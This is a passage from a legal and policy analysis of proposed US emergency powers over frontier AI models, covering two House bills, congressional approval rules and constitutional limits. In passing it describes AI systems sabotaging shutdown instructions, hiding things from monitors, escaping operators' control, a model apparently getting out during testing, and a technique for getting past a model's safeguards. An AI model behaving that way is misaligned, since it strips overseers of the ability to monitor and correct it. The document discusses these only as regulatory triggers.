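The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. The technical fix was a single filter against the technique Amazon had found, and CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick described by DW. Legion, a legal technology startup that used Fable 5, had sued the government on June 23 (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It dropped the suit after the controls ended (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments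 on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court ruled in the case on whether the order was lawful.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary license applications. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told another member that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow President Trump's June executive order. That order set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The export-control order was a one-time emergency measure, but it now gave developers a continuing reason to take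 part in the voluntary system.

Supporters of the order could fairly answer that it worked. The government acted three days after the launch, got a fix and withdrew the order within 18 days. A statute would have to be about as fast, or a President worried about a model would keep using export law. But Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that even if the decision was right, it was a serious problem that officials had to improvise with laws meant for other things and gave the company no due process.

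### What two House bills would allow

US House members introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* and the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Both would give the government emergency powers over AI models. The table compares the official texts, including the House version of the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that offer others a system that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Any that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
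| Who issues an order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce, consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security |
| What allows it | An incident has occurred outside testing | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What it can restrict | Use of the model, up to full shutdown | Development, release and use inside the company |
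| Length | No end date | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if willful |
| Appeal within the agency | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days | Hearing request within 10 days, decision within 30 |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order | Federal district court there, after a final order |
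| Role of Congress | Receives a report | Receives each order within three days and a report every six months |

Neither bill gives Congress a vote on an order.

The AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of incident: a system sabotages an instruction to shut it down, hides something from a monitoring mechanism, escapes its operators' control, or behaves in a way its developer did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Only the last kind requires harm, but all four require the system to have done something. Gaining a dangerous ability would therefore not count as an incident, though hiding that ability from a monitoring mechanism would.

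The sponsors describe the bill more broadly than its text supports. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a response to both the Anthropic episode and the Hugging Face intrusion, and says Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". But a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards fits none of the bill's four kinds of incident. The Hugging Face case is less clear. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, but it defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". A lawyer could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the model got out. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of a structured test, a term the bill doesn't define.

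If a company appeals and the Secretary of Homeland Security does not answer within five days, the bill treats the silence as a refusal. The Secretary could therefore keep a model offline by ignoring the appeal, and the company would have to go to court.

The FRONTIER Act can apply before an incident occurs. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control. A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

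Read literally, this means that the risk must exist now, but the harm could still be far off. On that reading, a Secretary might treat OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra as nearly enough, and something close to a capability event would then trigger the order. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that, and that good safeguards can make a very capable model safe to release. On either reading, capability alone would not produce an order, because the Secretary must first choose to make a finding about risk.

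The orders come in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer if the danger is too urgent to allow it. That order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only with a full written finding. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. A developer could face about four and a half months of restrictions before the first renewal.

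Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order end without issuing a final one, apparently no court could ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. An order that lasted 18 days, as the restriction on Fable 5 did, could therefore end without ordinary court review. The developer would still get a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the government would have to show its evidence and justify the order. The bill also bars a second provisional order on the same facts.

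According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these orders would be the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text names the President specifically and lets developers sue over any other attempt. But this might not have stopped the June letter, because Commerce relied on the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would get the models, and its lawyers could argue that this was a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk. To prevent the use of export law as well, the bill would have to mention it explicitly.

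The bill's coverage could also shrink over time. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the emergency powers.

The earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would instead have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a product that a private verifier found too dangerous to release, as Hadfield wrote in the Washington Examiner. The developer would get a judge's decision before its product was blocked, but the process would be slower. Bullock thought the draft's enforcement was weak because it did not clearly require developers to act on their verifiers' recommendations.

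He still called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he opposed passing it as written because it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's block on state laws is narrower, covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it has no end date. Part of Bullock's case for a federal law is that agencies cannot build technical expertise in days or even months. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. An agency that hired its first experts on the day of a certification would probably use its powers badly, even if Congress had written them well.

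### Six powers, from reports to shutdown

A trigger could give an agency anything from a right to information to the power to turn off a model. Stronger powers should require a more demanding finding and a faster appeal. The table lists terms a drafter might start from.

| Power | What the official must find | Length | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Nothing beyond the certification | One year, unless Congress ends it sooner | Ordinary lawsuit; the reports continue |
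| Access for testing | Nothing beyond the certification | One year, unless Congress ends it sooner | Agency hearing on secrecy and security terms |
| Security order | A specific weakness in the developer's safeguards | Until the developer fixes it, up to 45 days | Agency hearing within 10 days |
| Limit on release | A serious risk from wider access that a security order would not remove | 45 days, unless Congress extends it | Agency hearing within 10 days, then court |
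| Suspension of training | A serious risk from building the model or using it inside the company | 45 days, with a new finding every 15 | Court hearing within 10 days |
| Shutdown | An immediate danger from a model already in use | 45 days, with a new finding every 7 | Court hearing within 5 days |

Reporting places little burden on a developer, but reports have to arrive in time. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The Senate votes on Day 17 in the illustrative fast track, so a report that took 15 days would reach members two days before the vote. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident would suit a trigger much better.

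Testing is also a light burden if it does not delay a release. The June executive order made it voluntary, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department program. Some of those tests could be classified, and they would look for signs of loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. After a certification, developers should be required to give the government access, because members of Congress would otherwise have to vote based on whatever the developer had chosen to share. Most disputes between the agency and the developer would be about who could see trade secrets and where, and a hearing officer can settle those quickly.

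A security order would require better safeguards without taking the model off the market. It might require stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or a filter like the one that ended the Anthropic dispute. If Commerce had been able to demand that filter in June, perhaps with a week to install it, users might never have lost access. The government could object that attackers would also have had that week to use the technique. How serious that risk was depends on how much the technique revealed, which the government and Anthropic disputed.

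Limits on release let some people use a model before others. The letter of June 26 worked this way, and Anthropic said that it opened Mythos 5 to US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, according to Mayer Brown, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Such limits are a useful compromise for a model that is good at hacking, because defenders can find flaws before attackers have the same tool. The June 12 order, by contrast, was meant to restrict only foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners, so the order led to a shutdown. A statute should require the official, before imposing a limit, to check that the company can apply it.

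A drafter worried about AI that improves AI needs to give the government power over training and internal use, since such a system could do its work without reaching a customer. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help with a system that its developer kept to itself. A FRONTIER Act order could stop both training and internal use. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover later models that the developer trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. That would prevent a company from copying the dangerous ability into a model with a new name, but it could also halt much of the company's research. Competitors would continue their work, so the official issuing the order should have to explain why stopping one developer would reduce the danger.

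Shutdown affects the most people. Anthropic said hundreds of millions had access to Fable 5, although its older models stayed available throughout. Hospitals, banks or power companies that depend on a model could have trouble within hours of losing it. The AI Kill Switch Act sensibly directs officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and possible measures include moving users to a backup or an earlier version. It also requires the company to preserve the model and its records so investigators can find out what happened. No order can shut down a model whose weights are already public, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

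The FRONTIER Act is meant to keep orders proportionate partly through its rules for ending them. The Secretary must lift any part of an order that the danger no longer justifies, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks for this. A trigger should also require the official, when issuing an order, to explain in writing why each weaker power would not be enough.

### What happens if Congress does nothing

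Congress also has to choose whether these powers continue or end if it doesn't vote in time. They would continue under a disapproval rule, like the one for base closures, and end under an approve-or-expire rule.

The *ARTICLE ONE Act*, a June 2026 House bill from Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, would end many national emergency declarations after 30 days unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving them. A resolution still in committee after ten days would be discharged automatically. The Senate could debate the motion to take up the resolution for four hours and the resolution itself for ten, while the House would have two hours. Approved emergencies would need new approval every year.

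The difference between the rules is largest when the President wants to keep the restriction. Suppose every member votes. Under a disapproval rule, opponents need a majority in both chambers to pass their resolution, then 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto. The President can therefore keep the restriction with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. Under an approve-or-expire rule, the President needs 218 representatives and 51 senators, or 50 senators if the Vice President breaks a tie. If the approval resolution never reaches the floor, the restriction expires without a vote.

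The first 2019 attempt to end the southern border emergency failed when the House voted 248 to 181 to override President Trump's veto, short of the required two-thirds. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, the emergency would have needed majority approval to continue, so the same votes would have ended it, with the President's side 34 short of a majority. A few members might have voted differently if the emergency's survival had depended on them, but probably not 34.

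When the President opposes the restriction, the approve-or-expire rule works against Congress. A resolution to extend the restriction would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In practice, a President willing to veto the resolution could usually have the Secretary withdraw the order first. So a restriction would continue under this rule only if a House majority, a Senate majority and the President all agreed.

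Both July bills leave Congress with little control over how long the government's orders last. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no sunset, or automatic end date. Final orders under the FRONTIER Act do have one, but the Secretary can renew them without Congress's approval. To end either kind of order against the President's wishes, Congress would have to pass a law over a veto, and neither bill provides a fast-track procedure for doing so.

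### Endless emergencies and sudden lapses

Emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act have generally continued until a President chose to end them, which is good reason to fear a disapproval rule. With AI, an administration could also claim a security risk as a pretext to punish a company it disliked or win a concession from it. The evidence from June does not establish that this happened. Kessler insisted that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, and the controls were lifted after a technical review. But an order issued as a pretext could have looked the same from outside, with a private letter, little evidence for the company to answer and no review by other departments. The June letter also had no end date and was to stay in force until Commerce sent another, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

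An approve-or-expire rule would limit the damage from such an order to a few weeks. But the powers could lapse while the danger remained, and under Roy's bill this could happen in several ways. The bill's 30-day period includes every calendar day, so an emergency that began on August 1 could lapse before members returned in September. The bill allows Congress to be recalled, but only if both minority leaders agree and Congress has formally adjourned for more than three days. The deadline is postponed only if an attack or other emergency physically prevents members from meeting.

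Each chamber could also change the list of powers it approved. If the House kept four powers and the Senate kept three, the bill has no procedure for settling the difference, and all the powers would end on the thirtieth day even though both chambers had voted to keep some of them. An AI trigger could avoid this by requiring both chambers to vote on the same text, as the one-sentence extension would.

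Thirty days would also be too short for the illustrative calendar, in which the President has until Day 30 to sign or veto. If the President vetoed on that day, the powers would expire before Congress could vote to override. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days would leave time for an override by Day 35. If a recess delayed the vote, the powers could continue until the new voting date, with the same 30-day outer limit.

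A lapse matters little if the problem is a missing filter, since 45 days is plenty of time to fix it. If a model can help people build biological weapons and the developer plans to publish its weights, a lapse could be irreversible, whereas a company can usually recover from losing six weeks of sales. This is a strong argument for a disapproval rule, but it assumes that officials are right about the danger, and it would apply just as well to any emergency power a President might want.

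A reasonable compromise is to use both rules. Reporting and testing could continue for a year unless Congress stopped them, since a mistaken order would do little harm and members would still want the information. Limits on release, suspension of training and shutdown could end after 45 days unless Congress extended them. The fast track would guarantee a vote on extension, so a majority that wanted to keep these stronger powers would have a fair chance to do so, subject to the veto. The most important powers would then be the most likely to lapse, which critics could object to, but they are also the powers that an administration could most easily abuse.

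The statute should treat a rejected extension differently from one that never reached a vote. If either chamber voted no, the stronger powers could end at once. If either chamber had failed to vote by Day 45, the powers could continue for ten more days, once only. Leaders who supported the restrictions could therefore gain at most ten days by stalling. Developers could also try to outlast the 45 days, so the count should pause whenever a company refused access for testing.

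The last choice is whether officials may act again after an order or emergency lapses. If Congress did not approve a President's emergency, Roy's bill would bar the President from declaring another over the same circumstances for the rest of that presidential term. This goes too far for AI, since one missed vote in August could protect a model for more than three years. Without a limit, though, a Secretary could issue the same order every 45 days. The FRONTIER Act allows a second provisional order only if the facts are "materially different," which suits software better. A Secretary could issue another order after a new version of the model or a worse test result, but not merely because they disagreed with Congress.

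## Testing the design against the Constitution

A developer that loses the right to release a model will probably sue within days, so a trigger has to hold up in court as well as pass Congress. The Supreme Court decided long ago that Congress can make a law depend on a later finding, but that one chamber can't cancel an agency's order by itself. Free speech is the least certain area. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study by researchers at two AI safety organizations, note that the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

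### Each chamber sets its own rules

Under Article I, section 5 of the Constitution, each chamber decides its own rules of procedure. The fast-track clauses of a statute are therefore House and Senate rules, even though the President signs them. The 1984 reorganization law acknowledges that either chamber can change its fast-track procedure "at any time, in the same manner and to the same extent" as any other rule. Leaving such a clause out of an AI trigger would make no difference, because the power comes from the Constitution. The House used this power in 2025 to stop the countdown to tariff votes.

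Courts would rarely help a member who sued to restore a canceled vote. In *United States v. Ballin* (1892), the Supreme Court held that a chamber may set its own rules as long as they respect constitutional limits and individual rights and bear a reasonable relation to their purpose. The Constitution does not require a vote on an AI resolution, so a chamber can cancel one without exceeding those limits. Under *Raines v. Byrd*, the member would also have trouble showing standing to sue.

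A developer would do no better by arguing that Congress had broken its own fast-track rules. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court decided that judges must accept a bill as properly passed if the presiding officers of both chambers have signed it. So nobody can get a court to order the vote or to overturn the resulting law on the ground that debate ended an hour early.

A drafter can still make switching the procedure off more embarrassing. One model is the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, which concerns federal duties that cost states and cities money. If House leaders propose a special rule that waives the act's protections, any member can object. The House then debates for 20 minutes and votes on whether to consider the special rule. A similar clause in the emergencies law would have let one Democrat force a separate vote on stopping the tariff clock. Republican leaders might have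 won that vote, and a majority could also repeal the clause, but each member would have had to take a public position.

The expiry date of the interim powers belongs in a different part of the statute from the fast-track clauses. The House can exclude days from its own committee's deadline, but only a law can extend a 45-day shutdown order, because an extension would change the developer's legal position. If House leaders stopped counting days toward the deadline for a vote, the order would still expire on Day 45. This protects developers from an indefinite order, but it also lets leaders who dislike a restriction end it by preventing the vote.

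### A later Congress can undo the trigger

The Supreme Court recognized in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next. Even if the trigger required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal, a later Congress could repeal it by ordinary law. Congress abolished the Medicare board that way in 2018, although the 2010 act set out a special repeal procedure.

A later Congress could also weaken the statute without repealing it. A spending bill could forbid the certifier to use any money for certification, or a defense bill could exempt military models. To prevent this, some statutes provide that no later law overrides them unless it mentions them by name. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Court explained that such a clause does not bind a later Congress, which can override the earlier law by implication. The clause is still worth including because it makes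 an accidental repeal less likely.

The same principle limits what supporters can offer the industry in return for its backing. They might promise that Congress will add no new powers for five years, or that federal law will keep blocking state rules for ten. A later Congress could break either promise with an ordinary bill.

### Why one chamber cannot cancel an order

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the power of a single chamber of Congress to overturn the Attorney General's decision to let an immigrant remain in the country. The House had used that power against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. Under the ruling, if Congress wants to change the legal rights of people outside Congress, both chambers must pass a measure and send it to the President.

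The Court applied this broadly later that year, affirming rulings against similar vetoes by committees and by both chambers acting without the President, according to the Government Publishing Office. Congress then rewrote several laws to require joint resolutions, but the War Powers Resolution still provides for Congress to order troops home by a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the President.

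Under settled law, the House could not by itself lift a limit that an AI trigger placed on a model's release. Both chambers together could lift it only if the President had a chance to veto their decision. A statute also could not require a developer to get a congressional committee's permission to release a model.

*Chadha* also rules out ending the stronger powers as soon as either chamber rejects an extension, as suggested earlier. If the Senate voted no on Day 17, it would free the developer 28 days early, which is a one-chamber veto. Giving the agency ten extra days when a chamber fails to vote has a milder form of the same defect, because one chamber's vote would decide whether the order lasted 45 days or 55. The safe rule is that the powers last 45 days unless an enacted joint resolution shortens or extends them.

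An approve-or-expire rule passes this test even though a single chamber can let the powers lapse by refusing to extend them. Congress and the President set the expiry date when they enacted the statute, so a chamber that votes no doesn't change the law. The 1984 reorganization law worked this way, treating either chamber's failure to act as disapproval. This form complies with the Court's rule because the rule is about how Congress makes law. A skeptic could still reasonably call the difference from a one-chamber veto artificial, since a single chamber gets nearly the same practical power in both cases.

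In *Chadha*, the Court removed the one-chamber veto and left the Attorney General's power in place. If an AI statute contained an invalid veto, a court might likewise remove the veto and let the agency keep its power to shut down models, which could leave the agency stronger than Congress intended. The statute should therefore include a fallback clause that ends the interim powers on a fixed date if a court strikes down any check on them.

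### How much Congress can leave to an official

*Field v. Clark* also settled that Congress can make a law's effect depend on a later event. The Tariff Act of 1890 admitted sugar, coffee and some other goods duty-free, but required the President to suspend that treatment for any country that charged unreasonable duties on American products. Importers argued that Congress had given the President its lawmaking power. The Court disagreed because Congress had already decided what would follow, and the President only had to find that the event had occurred. An AI certification has the same structure, although a model's ability is harder to establish than a foreign tariff.

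Most modern statutes leave officials more to decide than that. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed this as long as Congress provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Under *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress must make clear the general policy an agency should pursue and the boundaries of its power, and the standards must let courts and the public tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress has to give more guidance when an agency's action could affect the whole economy than when it settles a small technical point, such as which grain elevators count as "country elevators".

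That case concerned a phone and internet subsidy fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much telecommunications companies must pay into it, and at the start of 2022 the rate was 25.2% of covered revenue. The statute sets no maximum, but it requires the agency to collect an amount "sufficient" for the subsidies, which the Court read as both a floor and a ceiling. The statute also describes the services to support as "evolving", but only essential, affordable and widely used services qualify. The Court upheld the system six to three.

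That reasoning supports a trigger whose tests will go out of date. The statute could define an ability and let the certifier replace the benchmarks for it, much as the FCC updates the list of services. Congress would not need to include a number, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for the law to be valid. The challengers had argued that only a numerical limit could restrain the FCC's power to collect money. The Supreme Court answered that a verbal standard can restrain an agency tightly and that an agency can have almost unlimited power even under a numerical limit.

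A developer might also argue that lawful parts of the design, such as a flexible threshold and advice from a private verifier, are unlawful in combination. A lower court accepted a similar argument against the phone fund, but the Supreme Court rejected it.

A vague grant of power would be much riskier. If Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to take whatever action was needed to keep AI safe, a court would find hardly any limits on that power. The statute should identify the models covered, list the powers, require a specific finding for each, and set an end date.

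It is uncertain how long the Court will keep the intelligible-principle test. The Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). But Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether the test works at all in a dissent joined by two other justices, SCOTUSblog reports. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, a Cato Institute article, argues that no precedent would stop the Court from striking down a law in a future case. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the Court's interest in doing so is fading because it now has other ways to restrain agencies. A trigger with a defined capability, a short list of powers and a 45-day limit would have a good chance of surviving whether or not the Court keeps the test.

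### The tariff ruling and emergency powers

The major questions doctrine is one of those other restraints. When an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, courts look for clear permission from Congress. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to federal approval of AI models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the necessary authority. They also warn against relying on the Defense Production Act, which is mainly a tool for securing supplies.

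Courts can reject a President's reliance on general statutory language, as the Supreme Court did in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency, and President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. Six justices held that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Congress had granted tariff powers explicitly in other laws, and no President had claimed such a power under the Act in nearly fifty years.

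Only three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Roberts's statement that the doctrine has no exception for emergency laws therefore lacked a majority. But a majority had already rejected a similar argument for an emergency exception in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a case about student loans, so a drafter should assume that the doctrine applies in emergencies.

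Roberts contrasted the emergency law with other tariff statutes. One caps a temporary tariff at 15% and 150 days, and others require investigations or public hearings first. Under the government's reading of the emergency law, a President could impose any tariff for any length of time, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop it. Roberts also quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

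A trigger with fixed limits and an approve-or-expire rule resembles the laws he approved of. The AI Kill Switch Act has no end date, but it plainly states the power to shut down a system, so vagueness is not its main weakness. A law that merely let an agency "regulate frontier models" during an emergency would invite the same legal challenge as the tariffs. The text should name each power in ordinary words, such as delaying a release or suspending training. If Congress wants developers to pay for testing, it should authorize the charge separately, because the Court held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

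Clear wording also matters because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a judge would decide what "imminent" means, even if the Secretary's interpretation was reasonable.

The tariff ruling would have given Anthropic an argument against the June 2026 export order, which also put an existing law to a new use. It is hard to say whether that argument would have succeeded. Roberts tied his reasoning closely to the tariff power, which belongs to Congress alone in peacetime. Export controls are closer to foreign affairs, where the three dissenters would have given the President more discretion.

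Even a clear grant of power could be useless if the agency has to follow ordinary administrative timetables. According to Mark and Scher, a major rule can need up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. If both reviews take their full time, the process takes at least 210 days, while the powers would last only 45 days. An order to one developer would not normally need public comment, but a list of tests for the whole industry probably would. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI approval rules from both White House review and public comment. A milder exemption seems enough here. The list could take effect at once, and the agency could take comments afterwards and revise it.

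### Model releases and free speech

A prior restraint blocks speech before it happens instead of punishing the speaker afterwards, and courts usually presume that it violates the First Amendment. An order against an AI model can be a prior restraint only if what it blocks is speech.

Mark and Scher conclude that First Amendment protection differs for different parts of a model. People write training algorithms in readable code and discuss them with one another, so the First Amendment probably protects them. It probably does not protect a model's weights, because they are numbers that instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn what someone thinks. It probably protects the text a model produces as the speech of the person using the model.

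They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged the license he needed to publish an encryption program. He won in the lower courts because he was using the code to communicate ideas to other researchers. No other court has to follow that decision, and later courts have often upheld limits on what software does, including code for making untraceable guns.

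Critics could answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can restrict the weights without restricting the speech. Mark and Scher compare software to a skyscraper, where the elevator shafts are functional and the architecture is expressive, but they concede that the two are harder to separate in a model. The Supreme Court has also protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). If the government shuts down a model with hundreds of millions of users, some will argue that it has cut off their access to information. That argument seems to me stronger against a complete shutdown than against a delay, since people don't yet rely on an unreleased model.

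An order against publishing research carries the most constitutional risk. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The phrase is from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, when the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court ruled.

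In 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The intrusions of 2026 give the government better evidence of danger, but to block a research paper it would still have to show that the particular paper would cause such harm. Interim authority should therefore exclude research papers. This leaves a gap, because a developer could publish its method while an order held back the model. In an extreme case, such as a working recipe for a biological weapon, the government could ask a judge to block publication of that one document.

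Limits on releasing a model are easier to defend because they resemble licensing. Mark and Scher say that if the model is speech, a licensing system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. These safeguards may be unnecessary if the limit is unrelated to the speech's content.

A test of whether a model can break into a computer network fits that description fairly well. A test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen depends on the content of its answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show a compelling interest and a restriction narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard for biological weapons, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). There the Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve disputes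 peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. The comparison is imperfect because that ban covered help to listed groups, whereas a limit on release would affect everyone who wanted to use the model.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) may help the government more. The Court upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though about 170 million Americans used it. The justices assumed the law burdened speech but applied a more lenient test, because the government's concern about data collection did not depend on what users posted. The government could use the same reasoning to defend a trigger based on hacking ability, though it could not point to a foreign owner.

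Another objection is that safety requirements could have side effects. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. A government order to retrain a model could likewise change its answers on politics. To reduce that risk, a security order should specify the required result, such as blocking one technique, and leave the method to the developer.

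The most useful protection would be a fast route to a judge. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board, requires the censor to go to court so that the speaker does not have to sue. In 1971 the Court gave customs officials 14 days to start a court case after seizing obscene material and 60 days to finish it. A cautious drafter could require the Commerce Department to ask a court to confirm any limit on release within ten days. If courts later decided that model weights were not speech, this step would have been unnecessary, but it would have required only some quick work by government lawyers.

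### Shutting down a model before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is enough by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

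Due process protects a developer only if it has a protected interest to lose. *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) requires a legitimate claim to a benefit rather than a mere hope of receiving it. A developer whose model has paying customers has a strong claim, while one whose model is still in training has a weaker claim. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when a developer's right to release a model begins. A trigger could make that right subject to interim orders from the start.

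Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes away someone's property or license. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. But in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it let a city seize food it believed was rotten and hold the hearing later. Mark and Scher expect courts to let the government act against a dangerous AI model before a hearing too, since the possible harm is far greater than from rotten food.

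I find that likely for a real emergency, but the comparison leaves out the risk of a mistake. An inspector can usually tell whether poultry has gone bad, but experts can disagree for months about an AI test. An official who orders a shutdown should therefore give the developer the unclassified written evidence along with the order, for use at the court hearing that would follow within five days.

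Short orders could also escape review by expiring before a court rules. But in *Consumers' Research*, the Court ruled even though the rate had applied for only three months and the challengers had already paid, because the same dispute was likely to recur and would always end too soon for review. A developer could make the same argument after a 45-day order expired if it could reasonably expect to face another one.

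A developer might also complain, as Anthropic could have in June, that officials had restricted its model but not similar ones. Under *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a single person can win an equal-protection claim if the government had no rational reason to treat them differently from others in the same position. Mark and Scher think such a claim is very unlikely to succeed against an AI regulator. An official can weaken the claim further by explaining in writing why a competitor's model does not need the same order.

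The guaranteed vote also raises a problem under the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial. A resolution extending restrictions on one company's model could look like one. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected this claim from Kaspersky, a Russian software company whose products Congress had banned from federal computers, because the ban was meant to protect those computers, not to punish the company. An AI resolution should extend only the safety measures already in force and identify the certification by number, so that the company's name does not appear.

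A developer might also seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher note that money invested in a model might support such a claim. Courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building near a lake was not automatically a taking. A 45-day delay to protect the public would probably not require payment, even if it cost a developer billions of dollars in a fast-moving market.

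The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. Rules on testing should therefore forbid disclosing them outside the government. Congress could also pay a developer's proven losses, up to a limit, if a court later found that an order had no reasonable basis. That would be fairer to the company and might make officials more careful, but it might also make them hesitate to act on a real danger.

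### Design choices ranked by legal risk

The table starts with the safest choices. "Settled" means the Supreme Court has decided the point, and "prediction" means a court would have to apply older cases to something new.

| Design choice | Main legal issue | Risk | Basis | Safer drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joint resolution extends or ends the interim powers | *Chadha* | Very low | Settled | Use one fixed text for both chambers |
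| The powers expire after 45 days without an extension | *Chadha* | Very low | Settled | Put the date outside the fast-track clauses |
| The law sets deadlines for votes in each chamber | Each chamber's power over its rules | Very low in court, high in politics | Settled | Require a separate vote to switch them off |
| A finding by GAO starts only the vote | Separation of powers | Low | Prediction | Keep it separate from any finding that restricts a company |
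| The certifier updates tests for an ability defined in the law | Delegation | Low | Settled test, new use | Bar the certifier from changing the ability |
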